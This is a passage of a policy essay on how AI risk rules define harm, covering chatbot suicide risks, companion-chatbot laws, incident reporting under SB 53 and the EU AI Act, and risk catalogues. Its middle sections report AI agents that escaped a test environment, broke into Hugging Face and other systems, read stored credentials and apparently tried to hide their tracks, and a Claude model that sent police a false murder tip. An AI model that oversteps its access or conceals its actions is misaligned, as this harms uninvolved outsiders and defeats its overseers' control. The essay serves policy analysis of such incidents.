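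The deaths would also be very hard to detect. If 1 in 1,000 of these 1.5 million people would die by suicide in a year without the chatbot, the chatbot would raise the number of deaths from 1,500 to 1,650. Chance makes such a total vary by about 40 either way in a typical year, so a statistician with complete records could notice an increase of 150. But nobody routinely matches the company's records of conversations with coroners' records of deaths, and nobody would notice 150 more suicides in a worldwide total of more than 700,000 a year. The deaths that come to light are those where a family finds the conversations and goes to a lawyer.

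### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced changes within days of the Raine lawsuit. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company planned to pass conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that follows safety guidelines more consistently, strengthen protections for teenagers and let users name a trusted contact. Later that month it introduced parental controls.

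By late October 2025, the company had retrained its main model with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI reported three kinds of result:

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired answers, rated by clinicians | Acceptable answers in automated tests, before and after | Estimated fall in unacceptable answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
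| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the previous version of GPT-5. The automated tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so the 9% rate of unacceptable answers about suicide doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails people who confide in it. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests there is no clear standard for judging some answers.

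Emotional reliance is the most unusual of the three, since a user who prefers ChatGPT to his friends will probably use it more, which is in OpenAI's short-term interest. OpenAI nevertheless trains the model to encourage such users to seek human company, and it has made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models. But the company announced no score that a model must reach before release, and it wrote its own descriptions of a good answer.

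The results are good evidence that ChatGPT's answers changed. They do not establish that users are safer, because the tests use the quality of an answer as a proxy for what happens to the reader. On 30 October 2026, sixteen days after the eight states sued, OpenAI published a community safety report together with new protections for teenagers.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Some states have passed laws for chatbots that people treat as companions. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires these chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts by referring users to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it has to suggest a break every three hours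 and take measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for damages.

These laws apply based on the kind of product and the harm it might do to a single user, so they need no casualty threshold. Which products they cover is open to argument. California's definition includes systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but excludes those that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant like ChatGPT could plausibly meet this definition, even though most people use it for other things.

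Britain's Online Safety Act has a different gap. The law firm Katten's note *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Act leaves out chatbots that talk only to their user, don't search several websites or databases, and can't produce pornography. A simple companion app could meet all these conditions and still give a suicidal user terrible advice. In the EU, Paul, Weiss reports that under the Commission's transparency guidelines, long or sensitive conversations may need repeated reminders that the user is talking to an AI.

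There is little evidence so far that the laws work. Many users don't need reminding that a chatbot is software, and they can know this and still depend on it. Under SB 243, companies must report every year how often they referred users to crisis services, but the first reports are not due until July 2027. The figures will be difficult to interpret, because a rise in referrals could mean that a company has become better at detecting users in danger, that more of its users are in danger, or that its chatbot has started giving helpline numbers to users who are not in crisis. California could learn more by also requiring companies to have independent clinicians read a random sample of conversations, including some in which the software detected no danger.

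## Harm to outsiders from models under internal testing

Grok and ChatGPT were on the market when people complained about them. In 2026 several AI companies found that their models had also affected outsiders during internal tests that involved no customers. The outsiders included a technology company, account holders on other services and a police department, none of whom had agreed to take part.

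### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was behind them. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and Hugging Face had alerted the authorities.

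Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. The company had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release, and had weakened both models' usual refusals for the test. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

OpenAI disclosed the extent of the damage in stages. On 28 July it said the models had also entered four accounts on four other services, and had only read two of those accounts. It promised to notify the owners of the services, who may not be the account holders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report that followed on 26 August. The models had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and reached systems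 belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs. They had also broken into OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as login credentials.

### The false murder tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described less dramatic cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had run commands on a server they should have left alone, accessed restricted data, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

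One of the agencies, the Philadelphia Police Department, identified itself. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic had set the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. The model filled in the tip form on a police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

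| | Hugging Face | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Model's action | July 2026 | 18 July 2026 |
| How the outsider found out | its own security staff and software | a message from Anthropic on 7 October |
| When the public learned which company was responsible | 21 July | 9 October |

Anthropic judged that all these cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police agreed that the effect was small, since the site's records listed the tip as spam and it never reached the department's investigators. But the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

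Anthropic was judging what happened, while the police were also considering what could have happened. The police's safeguards kept the impact small after Anthropic's had let the tip through. If a similar tip named a neighbour as the killer and an officer believed it, the neighbour might face questioning and the victim's family might spend weeks hoping for an arrest. Anthropic deserves credit for finding and publishing the case, because the police had not known that a machine wrote the tip.

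Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The company found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later.

### Whether the AI Act covers a test

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by intended purpose, which a model in a laboratory may not have yet. Two exclusions in Article 2 also take much internal testing outside the Act. One covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and the other covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, cites the pre-market exclusion and notes that the duty to report serious incidents is also tied to market access.

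OpenAI could rely on both exclusions for its research prototype, which did most of the hacking, but less easily for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called only the prototype "pre-release", which suggests that Sol was already available, and a provider's duties for a model on the EU market don't obviously stop when its own staff test that model. A regulator could treat the breach as an incident involving a released model, or could decide that the duties don't apply because the unreleased prototype was the main cause.

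The pre-market exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Filling in forms on random webpages is hard to fit into that definition, although the phrase itself seems to describe Anthropic's use of live websites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025, so Anthropic might not qualify for the exclusion anyway, unless it was using the model to help develop a new one. Even if the exclusion does not apply, a false tip in Philadelphia has no obvious connection with the EU.

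### Whether either event was reportable

California's SB 53 does cover what happens inside a company, but it requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", of which it lists four kinds:

| Kind of incident | Hugging Face breach | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | no | no |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | no | no |
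| Loss of control that causes death or injury | no known injury | no known injury |
| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | arguable | no sign of it |

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, is less certain. It considers the answer "far from clear" under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. (New York's law had not taken effect at the time.)

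The doubt under SB 53 concerns the last row of the table. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, but not an escape from its own controls. Getting past a control isn't necessarily deception, though according to a headline in The Straits Times, investigations found the agents had tried to cover their tracks. The developer would also have to accept that the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called it "unprecedented" and said it showed that the models' hacking abilities work in real-world settings, which sounds like an admission that the risk was higher than people had thought. The official's answer is still the more natural reading for anyone who looks first for casualties.

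The Philadelphia tip is a much easier case because nobody was hurt and a false tip to the police is not among the kinds of conduct that count towards a catastrophe. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so its training may not have used enough computing power for it to qualify as a frontier model under SB 53.

The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Hugging Face breach would probably be serious enough for the five-day deadline if the Act's duties applied to it. The false tip probably would not be serious enough for either deadline.

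TNW's headline refers to a separate case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI reported it to the European Commission, although nothing was stolen and nobody had shown any measurable harm. Nobody has explained which obligation the company was fulfilling. TNW's reporter sees a gap here, because no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no concrete damage.

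### Whether the outsider has a right to know

Outsiders affected by an incident have no right to be told about it, even when the developer must report it. Under both SB 53 and the AI Act, the developer reports only to the authorities. SB 53 also lets members of the public report a critical safety incident. A company like Hugging Face that has already discovered an intruder can use this provision, but a police department that has filed a machine's message as spam would not know there was anything to report.

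Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that held personal data to warn the people whose data leaked. Hugging Face might therefore have to warn its users after a breach, but these laws do not clearly require OpenAI to warn Hugging Face. A court might decide that a developer who learns that its model has broken into a system must tell the system's owner. That would depend on national or state law, and the owner would have to know about the break-in to bring the case.

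In practice the companies told the outsiders voluntarily. Anthropic had already done so in another set of cases, which *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reviews. Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems during four hacking tests built by an outside partner. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026 and Anthropic found it only in August, so an organisation went about seven months without knowing that an AI model had been inside its systems.

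### Small events and larger ones

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses would not have helped Hugging Face or the police, because it describes jobs that a finished product does for a customer. Software that a police force buys to assess the reliability of tips could be high-risk, but a model that sends the police a false tip isn't doing anything on the list.

SB 53 addresses cyberattacks by unsupervised AI. The Hugging Face breach was a small example of the kind of event the law is meant to prevent, but it fell far below the law's thresholds. The state might receive a summary of the developer's next risk assessment, but not necessarily an account of the breach.

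Other incident-recording schemes have no such minimum. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, hosts a public monitor that sorts AI events into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face in Unprecedented Cyber* (2026) classes the breach as an incident because it compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, although no customer data was stolen. The entry doesn't represent the organisation's official view. The monitor also relies on events that have already become public, and an entry doesn't require anyone to act.

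### The case for reporting near misses

Before the breach, OpenAI had several near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In late May, according to Axios, an internal team noticed agents going online when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". No law clearly required the company to report them to anyone. A regulator who received a report in June might have asked why the test was still running, but might also not have read the report.

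Suppose one unauthorised intrusion in 100 causes serious damage. A regulator who hears only about serious damage will get the first report after 100 intrusions on average. Reports of every intrusion could let the regulator see the pattern after five or ten, while the damage is still small.

The Institute for Law & AI also argues that companies know far more than governments about the technology and may be reluctant to disclose what goes wrong. Mandatory reports would narrow that gap and give people who disagree about the risks real events to debate. Competitors could also learn from the reports. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins within days of OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that one company's report can prompt others to search their own records.

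### Cost and over-reporting

Anthropic's search for further break-ins shows how much work a broad reporting duty could create. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. In the second stage, Claude read those 9.2 million and found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Most of the flagged transcripts presumably contained nothing worse than a web address. If a law required companies to report every transcript flagged at the first stage, and an official spent one minute on each, 90 people would need a year to read them and could easily miss the four serious incidents.

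A duty to report incidents can also discourage companies from looking for them. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none, so it may look more dangerous and invite legal trouble. About two days before OpenAI published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company over the breach, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not use them to punish honest mistakes.

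OpenAI now wants a stronger SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's support is weak evidence that reporting would be cheap for every company, since a company of its size can afford compliance staff more easily than a small competitor.

Legislators could limit the burden by choosing a narrower trigger, such as a model entering an outsider's system without permission or submitting false information to a public authority, even if it causes no damage. This would cover the Hugging Face breach, the four break-ins at Anthropic and the false tip, but not millions of harmless web addresses. Companies could report serious cases at once and the rest in a quarterly summary, though they would still be the first to judge what counts.

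The reporting deadline matters as well as the trigger. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so Anthropic would have met it by telling the police nine days after finding the tip, and the police would have had the same complaint. To shorten the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip, a law would have to require companies to monitor tests that can reach the internet, or to keep those tests offline until they can monitor them.

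Telling the affected outsider would take much less work than reporting to a regulator. Once Anthropic had found the tip, it needed only to tell the police which tip was false and that a machine had written it. A developer can do that without first estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

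## What each kind of definition misses, compared across the cases

The table applies the three kinds of definition to harms from the earlier cases. The institution is the organisation that used or tested the system. The person-centred column relies mainly on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the catastrophe-centred column on California's SB 53. "Yes" means a rule of that kind would count the harm if the rule were in force and honestly applied.

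| Harm | Institution-centred | Person-centred | Catastrophe-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corporate-loan model costs a bank $200 million (invented) | Yes, the bank bears the loss | No, the list covers credit scores of people, not companies | No, far below $1 billion |
| A small-loan model refuses 3,000 reliable borrowers (invented) | Barely, as $300,000 in lost profit | Yes, credit scoring is a listed use | No, the losses are small and separate |
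| Dutch parents had to repay a year's childcare benefit over small errors | No, the tax authority recorded the money as recovered | Yes for the risk model, but the repayment rule was law, not software | No single incident |
| Robodebt charged Australians for debts they did not owe | Only years later, as legal costs | In principle, but the EU and US federal definitions of AI leave out fixed rules | No single incident |
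| Amsterdam's Smart Check wrongly flagged welfare applicants | Partly, as wasted investigations | Yes, screening benefit claims is a listed use | No, too small |
| A US hospital tool passed over sicker Black patients | No, it predicted costs accurately | Yes at a public hospital, doubtful at a private one | No, patients missed out one at a time |
| Patients allegedly lost nursing care because of nH Predict | No, an unchallenged denial saves the insurer money | Yes where a rule covers health insurance decisions, as Colorado's does | No, patients lost care one at a time |
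| 200 employers with the same CV-ranking tool shut parents out of jobs (invented) | No, each employer still fills its vacancies | Yes for the tool, but not for the pattern across employers | No deaths or property damage |
| Grok undressed women and children in photos | No, traffic on X rose | No, image generation was not a listed use, though the EU has since banned some of it | No deaths or property damage |
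| ChatGPT allegedly worsened users' suicidal crises | Only through lawsuits and bad publicity | Not on the EU list, but some US state laws cover companion chatbots | No, the deaths are separate |
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test | Partly, since they also broke into OpenAI's network | No, a model under test has no listed use | The right kind of conduct, but far too little damage |
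| Claude sent police a false murder tip | No, it cost Anthropic almost nothing | No, for the same reason | No |
| A model helps an attacker release a biological weapon (invented) | Only up to what the developer is worth | No, this is not a listed use | Yes |

The only "yes" in the last column is for an invented event. That partly reflects the choice of cases. A law meant to prevent disasters will look unimpressive when none of the real cases was a disaster on that scale.

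### Losses that fall on other people

An institution-centred grade leaves out most losses that the institution doesn't have to pay for, as well as systems that harm people by working as the institution intended. A reviewer looking for malfunctions would have passed both Robodebt's software, which divided annual pay by 26 correctly, and the hospital's tool, which was accurate about spending.

Victims can sometimes make the institution compensate them, but managers will weigh that expense by how likely it is. Suppose a practice saves an agency $10 million and costs claimants $30 million. If the agency sees a one-in-five chance of having to repay them in full, its expected repayment is $6 million, which still leaves it $4 million ahead on average. It has a financial reason to stop only if it puts the chance above one in three.

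Institution-centred grading still has good arguments in its favour. A bank knows the size of each loan portfolio but would have to guess how much a refusal would harm an applicant. It has a strong incentive to grade the corporate model correctly because it bears the losses from mistakes. Somebody at the bank is also responsible for the model and has the power to change it.

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Kaminski calls this approach enterprise risk management. Companies repeat the work after a product is in use, whereas assessments meant for public debate tend to happen once, before launch. Supporters also argue that staff will be less frank about a product's faults if they know the public will read their assessment. Kaminski takes these arguments seriously but doubts that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf when no outsider can check.

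Her scepticism seems right for the small-loan model. The bank has no repayment figures for the people it refused, and it loses little by refusing them, so institution-centred grading lacks two of its main advantages here.

### Unlisted uses and dispersed harm

Person-centred rules cover more of the table than the others, but most of them depend on somebody anticipating the use. They also deal with one system or one decision at a time, so the employers with the same CV-ranking tool could each comply while parents in the region ran out of places to apply. A rule about AI also cannot fix a harsh law, such as the Dutch all-or-nothing repayment rule.

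Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, explains why harm to a whole society is easy to overlook. Her example is a facial recognition system that discriminates against people of colour. It harms each person it treats unfairly, and those harms add up to a collective harm to the group. Smuha argues that it also harms society, because people it never scans have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Robodebt did similar damage to the rule of law when the department kept sending the same demands after tribunals had ruled against its method. That should worry even Australians who have never claimed a benefit.

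European law relies heavily on individuals to challenge harmful practices, and Smuha gives three reasons why they often don't:

- **The knowledge gap.** People may not know that a system has harmed them, or be able to prove it. The hospital's patients had no way to find out that the tool had ranked them by cost.
- **The threshold problem.** The harm to each person may be too small to justify a lawsuit, as with a million drivers who each overpay €40 for insurance.
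- **The egocentrism problem.** Someone may accept a practice because they benefit from it, although others bear the consequences. A person who gives an app their data in return for a free service may help a political campaign manipulate other voters.

She recommends borrowing from environmental law, which lets people obtain information, comment on projects and challenge public decisions without proving that they were harmed. For AI, she would add public impact assessments and an agency that monitors long-term effects on society.

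Damage to an interest such as equality or the rule of law is hard to measure. Inspectors can measure oil in a river, but they have no test to settle a disagreement about whether a hiring tool has damaged equality. Smuha accepts this and suggests dividing an interest such as the rule of law into more concrete parts, as some international indexes already do.

She was judging the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Legislators have since addressed some of her criticisms by adding a right to complain to the national authority and putting emotion recognition on the high-risk list. But her criticism that the rules assess each system in isolation still applies.

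### Harm that is small, slow or familiar

Catastrophe-centred rules leave out harm that is small or builds up over separate incidents. OpenAI's 2025 framework also leaves out familiar harm, such as a repeat of Robodebt.

The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader, but it still covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this a conceptual error. Less advanced models can also discriminate or give false information, and the damage can spread through every product built on them. An advanced model may increase such a risk rather than create a new type. On this view, a benefits agency that wrongly turned away 100,000 people could create a systemic risk even if it used an older, less advanced model.

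That would close a real gap, but it would also bring in many more models and leave providers less time for biological weapons.

Kaminski gives another reason to keep a separate category for disasters. In complex systems, many tiny failures can coexist with a few enormous ones. She quotes a physicist who compares such systems to a planet where most creatures are very short but nobody is surprised to see one a hundred feet tall. Someone who measured the first thousand creatures might not know the giants existed. Similarly, a long record of minor chatbot errors is a poor guide to the worst thing a model could do. But the worst event may be one that nobody has imagined, in which case it won't be on a list of weapons and cyberattacks.

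### Exceptions for fraud detection

Several rules make an exception for fraud-detection software, but its scope varies. The EU's exception covers financial fraud but not benefit fraud. Colorado's could cover any fraud-prevention technology, and OMB's rules for US federal agencies have no such exception. Once the EU's rules apply, a family in Amsterdam that loses three weeks' income because of a wrong fraud flag will have the high-risk protections if the city stopped its benefits, but not if its bank froze its account.

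The need for secrecy is a poor reason to exempt such software from testing, because a bank could measure how often its software freezes the wrong accounts without publishing how the software works.

### The risks developers write down

Developers also pay little attention to fraud that people commit with AI. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers describe with harms that later reached the news. Its main source was Hugging Face, where developers often publish a "model card", a document describing a model and its limits. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks, but 52,983 of those sections still contained the default template asking for the information.

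The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the remaining cards and sort them into seven categories. They did the same with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which groups news reports by event. For comparison, they used the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks.

| Category | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
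|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Nearly all the other mentions by developers concerned discrimination and toxic content (44%) or technical failures and limitations (37%). These are real problems, making up 27% and 24% of incidents, but developers said much less about how other people might misuse their models. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents, including one in which criminals used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars.

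Such a scam can fall outside all three kinds of definition. The developer loses nothing, no organisation uses the system to make decisions about the victims, and the victims' losses are far too small to count as a catastrophe.

Rao and colleagues' percentages include repeated mentions, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so the developers' column partly measures which text people copy. GPT-4o's categories matched the MIT repository's manual ones 83% of the time. The incidents come from the news, and journalists are less likely to report harm that is slow and hard to trace. The researchers therefore don't conclude that academics worry too much about social and economic harm.

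An incident count also ignores the number of victims. The database counts as one incident a Google image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll, after 11 rows of men. A scheme that sent unlawful debts to 430,000 people could also count as one incident. A regulator that allocated staff by these percentages would be following the number of news stories rather than the amount of harm.

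### Ranking harms by who suffers them

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to set priorities without assigning a number to each injury. They argue that most risk assessments serve the companies that develop and use AI and neglect the people it affects. Their data are 816 expert annotations, made in March and April 2024, of AI incidents in AIAAIC, another public collection. Each annotation records a type of harm and a group that suffered it.

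The method has three steps:

1. Someone ranks the groups from least to most severe. The researchers' example runs from artists (1) through workers (5), users (6) and vulnerable groups (7) to government (8) and the general public (9).
2. For each type of harm, the method calculates what share of the annotations falls on each group.
3. It plots the ranks against the cumulative shares and takes the area under the curve as the score. With *M* groups and an average victim rank of *r*, this works out as (*r* − ½) ÷ *M*.

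Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73. Financial and business harm came last, at 0.51. The order barely changed when Vei and colleagues swapped neighbouring groups in the ranking up to five times or when they deleted half the annotations at random.

The score depends on who was harmed, not on how badly. The physical harm category would score 0.5 if every harm in it were the death of a worker, while a category made up entirely of minor nuisances to the general public would score 0.94. The researchers say their ranking of groups is only an illustration and users can choose their own. Under other rankings, political and economic harm could score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. Swapping neighbouring groups in the ranking tests small disagreements, but a welfare-rights group might want to move vulnerable people to the top and government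 to the bottom.

The method's most useful feature may be that it requires someone to write the ranking down. A bank that grades its models by portfolio size also ranks some people's losses above others', but it doesn't have to state this in its policy. But experts, not victims, labelled the incidents, so the method does not yet give affected people the say that Vei and colleagues want for them.

### Kaminski, Ebers and Fry on risk-based rules

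Kaminski argues more broadly that calling harm a "risk" already narrows what the law will do about it. Regulators who think in terms of risk usually try to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom ask whether they should use it at all. Amsterdam did this when it reweighted Smart Check's training data, while benefit recipients objected to the scoring itself.

She also argues that risk regulation works best for harm that people can count, and that technical language can hide political choices. A developer can measure a difference in error rates between men and women, but somebody still has to decide how large a difference is fair.

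Most AI risk rules also provide no compensation. Robodebt's victims got their money through class actions, and a risk assessment in 2015 would have entitled them to nothing. Lawsuits can improve regulation too, by revealing dangers that the rules left out. Kaminski would keep risk regulation but consider adding individual rights and liability.

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the risk-based approach is right but the AI Act does not follow it strictly enough. He wants regulators to weigh benefits as well as harms, rely on evidence, treat technologies alike when they have the same effects, and correct classifications that turn out to be wrong. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research, which Ebers describes as independent.

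Ebers criticizes the Act for making limited use of case-by-case classification. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly describes the Act's method as an abstract assessment, in which legislators and the Commission set the risk levels and their criteria. A well-tested hiring tool therefore gets the same label as a carelessly made one. Ebers also points out that not using AI has downsides. A hospital that gave up risk scores would avoid the bias in its tool, but its doctors might overlook more of the patients who need extra nursing.

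Applying the same rules to all technologies would help many of the people in the table. Robodebt's arithmetic would be covered as a trained model is, since its letters would have done the same damage if a trained model had produced them.

Weighing total benefits against total harms is more troubling. If the invented European welfare agency gains €4.5 million a year from its fraud tool, and 4,000 innocent claimants lose €1,000 each, the tool passes by €500,000 even though the claimants receive none of the gain.

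A strict demand for evidence has a similar weakness, because somebody must first collect the evidence. Before Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the hospital's data, a regulator could have found little evidence against the tool. Ebers acknowledges that some harms are hard to measure and that risk-based rules usually need to be combined with other rules.

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, goes further than Kaminski, arguing that for some new systems nobody knows either the possible harms or their probability, so the word "risk" implies control over the future that regulators don't have. Fry also argues that risk categories reflect the views of powerful people. In one example, an online search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned mostly pictures of Black women. This kind of harm can affect how employers see people, although no single search result decides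 whether anyone gets a job.

The objection about probability has more force against company frameworks than against the EU's list, because a provider can match a product to a listed use without calculating anything. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* acknowledges that there was little evidence yet about how the new AI rules work in practice. But in its example from food safety, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain all applied the same EU requirement for risk-based inspections, and their scoring methods produced different results. National authorities could likewise reach different results under the AI Act.

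### Four remedies tested on the cases

A regulator could label a system high-risk if it met any one of the three definitions. This would work better than adding the losses together, which left the invented bank's ranking unchanged. Under this rule, the bank would have to test both models.

Companies might object if the person-centred part required them to publish sensitive internal assessments. Kaminski describes a compromise in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill in Congress, under which companies would keep the full documents private while a regulator published selected information. A combined definition would still leave out Grok's images and the false murder tip, which fit none of the three definitions it combines. It would also label many more systems high-risk, so regulators would need to set lighter duties for the less serious ones.

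US federal agencies classify their own AI uses, and they decided that 110 uses on OMB's presumed high-impact list were not high-impact. One independent reviewer, spending two days on each, could recheck them all in about a year. The reviewer could find out, for example, whether the health department's software still ranks reports about children in danger.

Random checks of private companies would need to carry penalties. If the invented Denver retailer saves $40,000 a year by leaving its hiring tool unlabelled, and a reviewer checks one company in 20 each year, the penalty has to exceed $800,000 to make labelling the cheaper choice. Because Colorado allows 60 days for corrections, the retailer would often pay nothing after a check. A reviewer also can't help if the definition itself is too narrow, as the EU's would have been for Robodebt.

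**Complaints that trigger reclassification.** Robodebt best supports this remedy. A rule requiring a new assessment after 20 tribunal decisions against income averaging might have stopped the scheme years earlier. The same rule would have failed the Dutch parents, because the highest court sided with the tax authority for years. For them, the trigger would have had to be the number and seriousness of complaints, whether or not the parents won.

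Complaints could also have led to quick action on Grok, whose victims could see the pictures. But they would not have helped the hospital's patients or a job applicant who did not know that software had ranked her. Smuha calls this the knowledge gap and proposes letting organisations complain without having to identify an injured individual. An equality body could then compare hundreds of rejections that look unremarkable individually.

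**Adding uses after incidents** makes better use of experience, but only after somebody has been harmed. The EU's ban on systems like Grok began to apply about 11 months after the surge in images, which was fast for legislation. The Commission could act sooner if it had the power to add a temporary entry outside the eight existing areas. The entry would lapse unless legislators confirmed it. To meet Ebers's demand for flexibility, the Commission would also have to remove entries that proved unnecessary.

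News reports alone would be a poor basis for such a list because they leave out many slow or hidden harms. Reports of near misses, like those before the Hugging Face breach, would help. Listing biological attacks only after the first one would be too late to prevent it.

The hospital tool is the hardest case for all four remedies. A combined definition could have labeled it high-risk, and an outside reviewer could have confirmed the label, but its accuracy test would still have shown no problem. Its patients had no reason to complain, and journalists had no incident to report. Researchers found the bias only because they had both the scores and the medical records.
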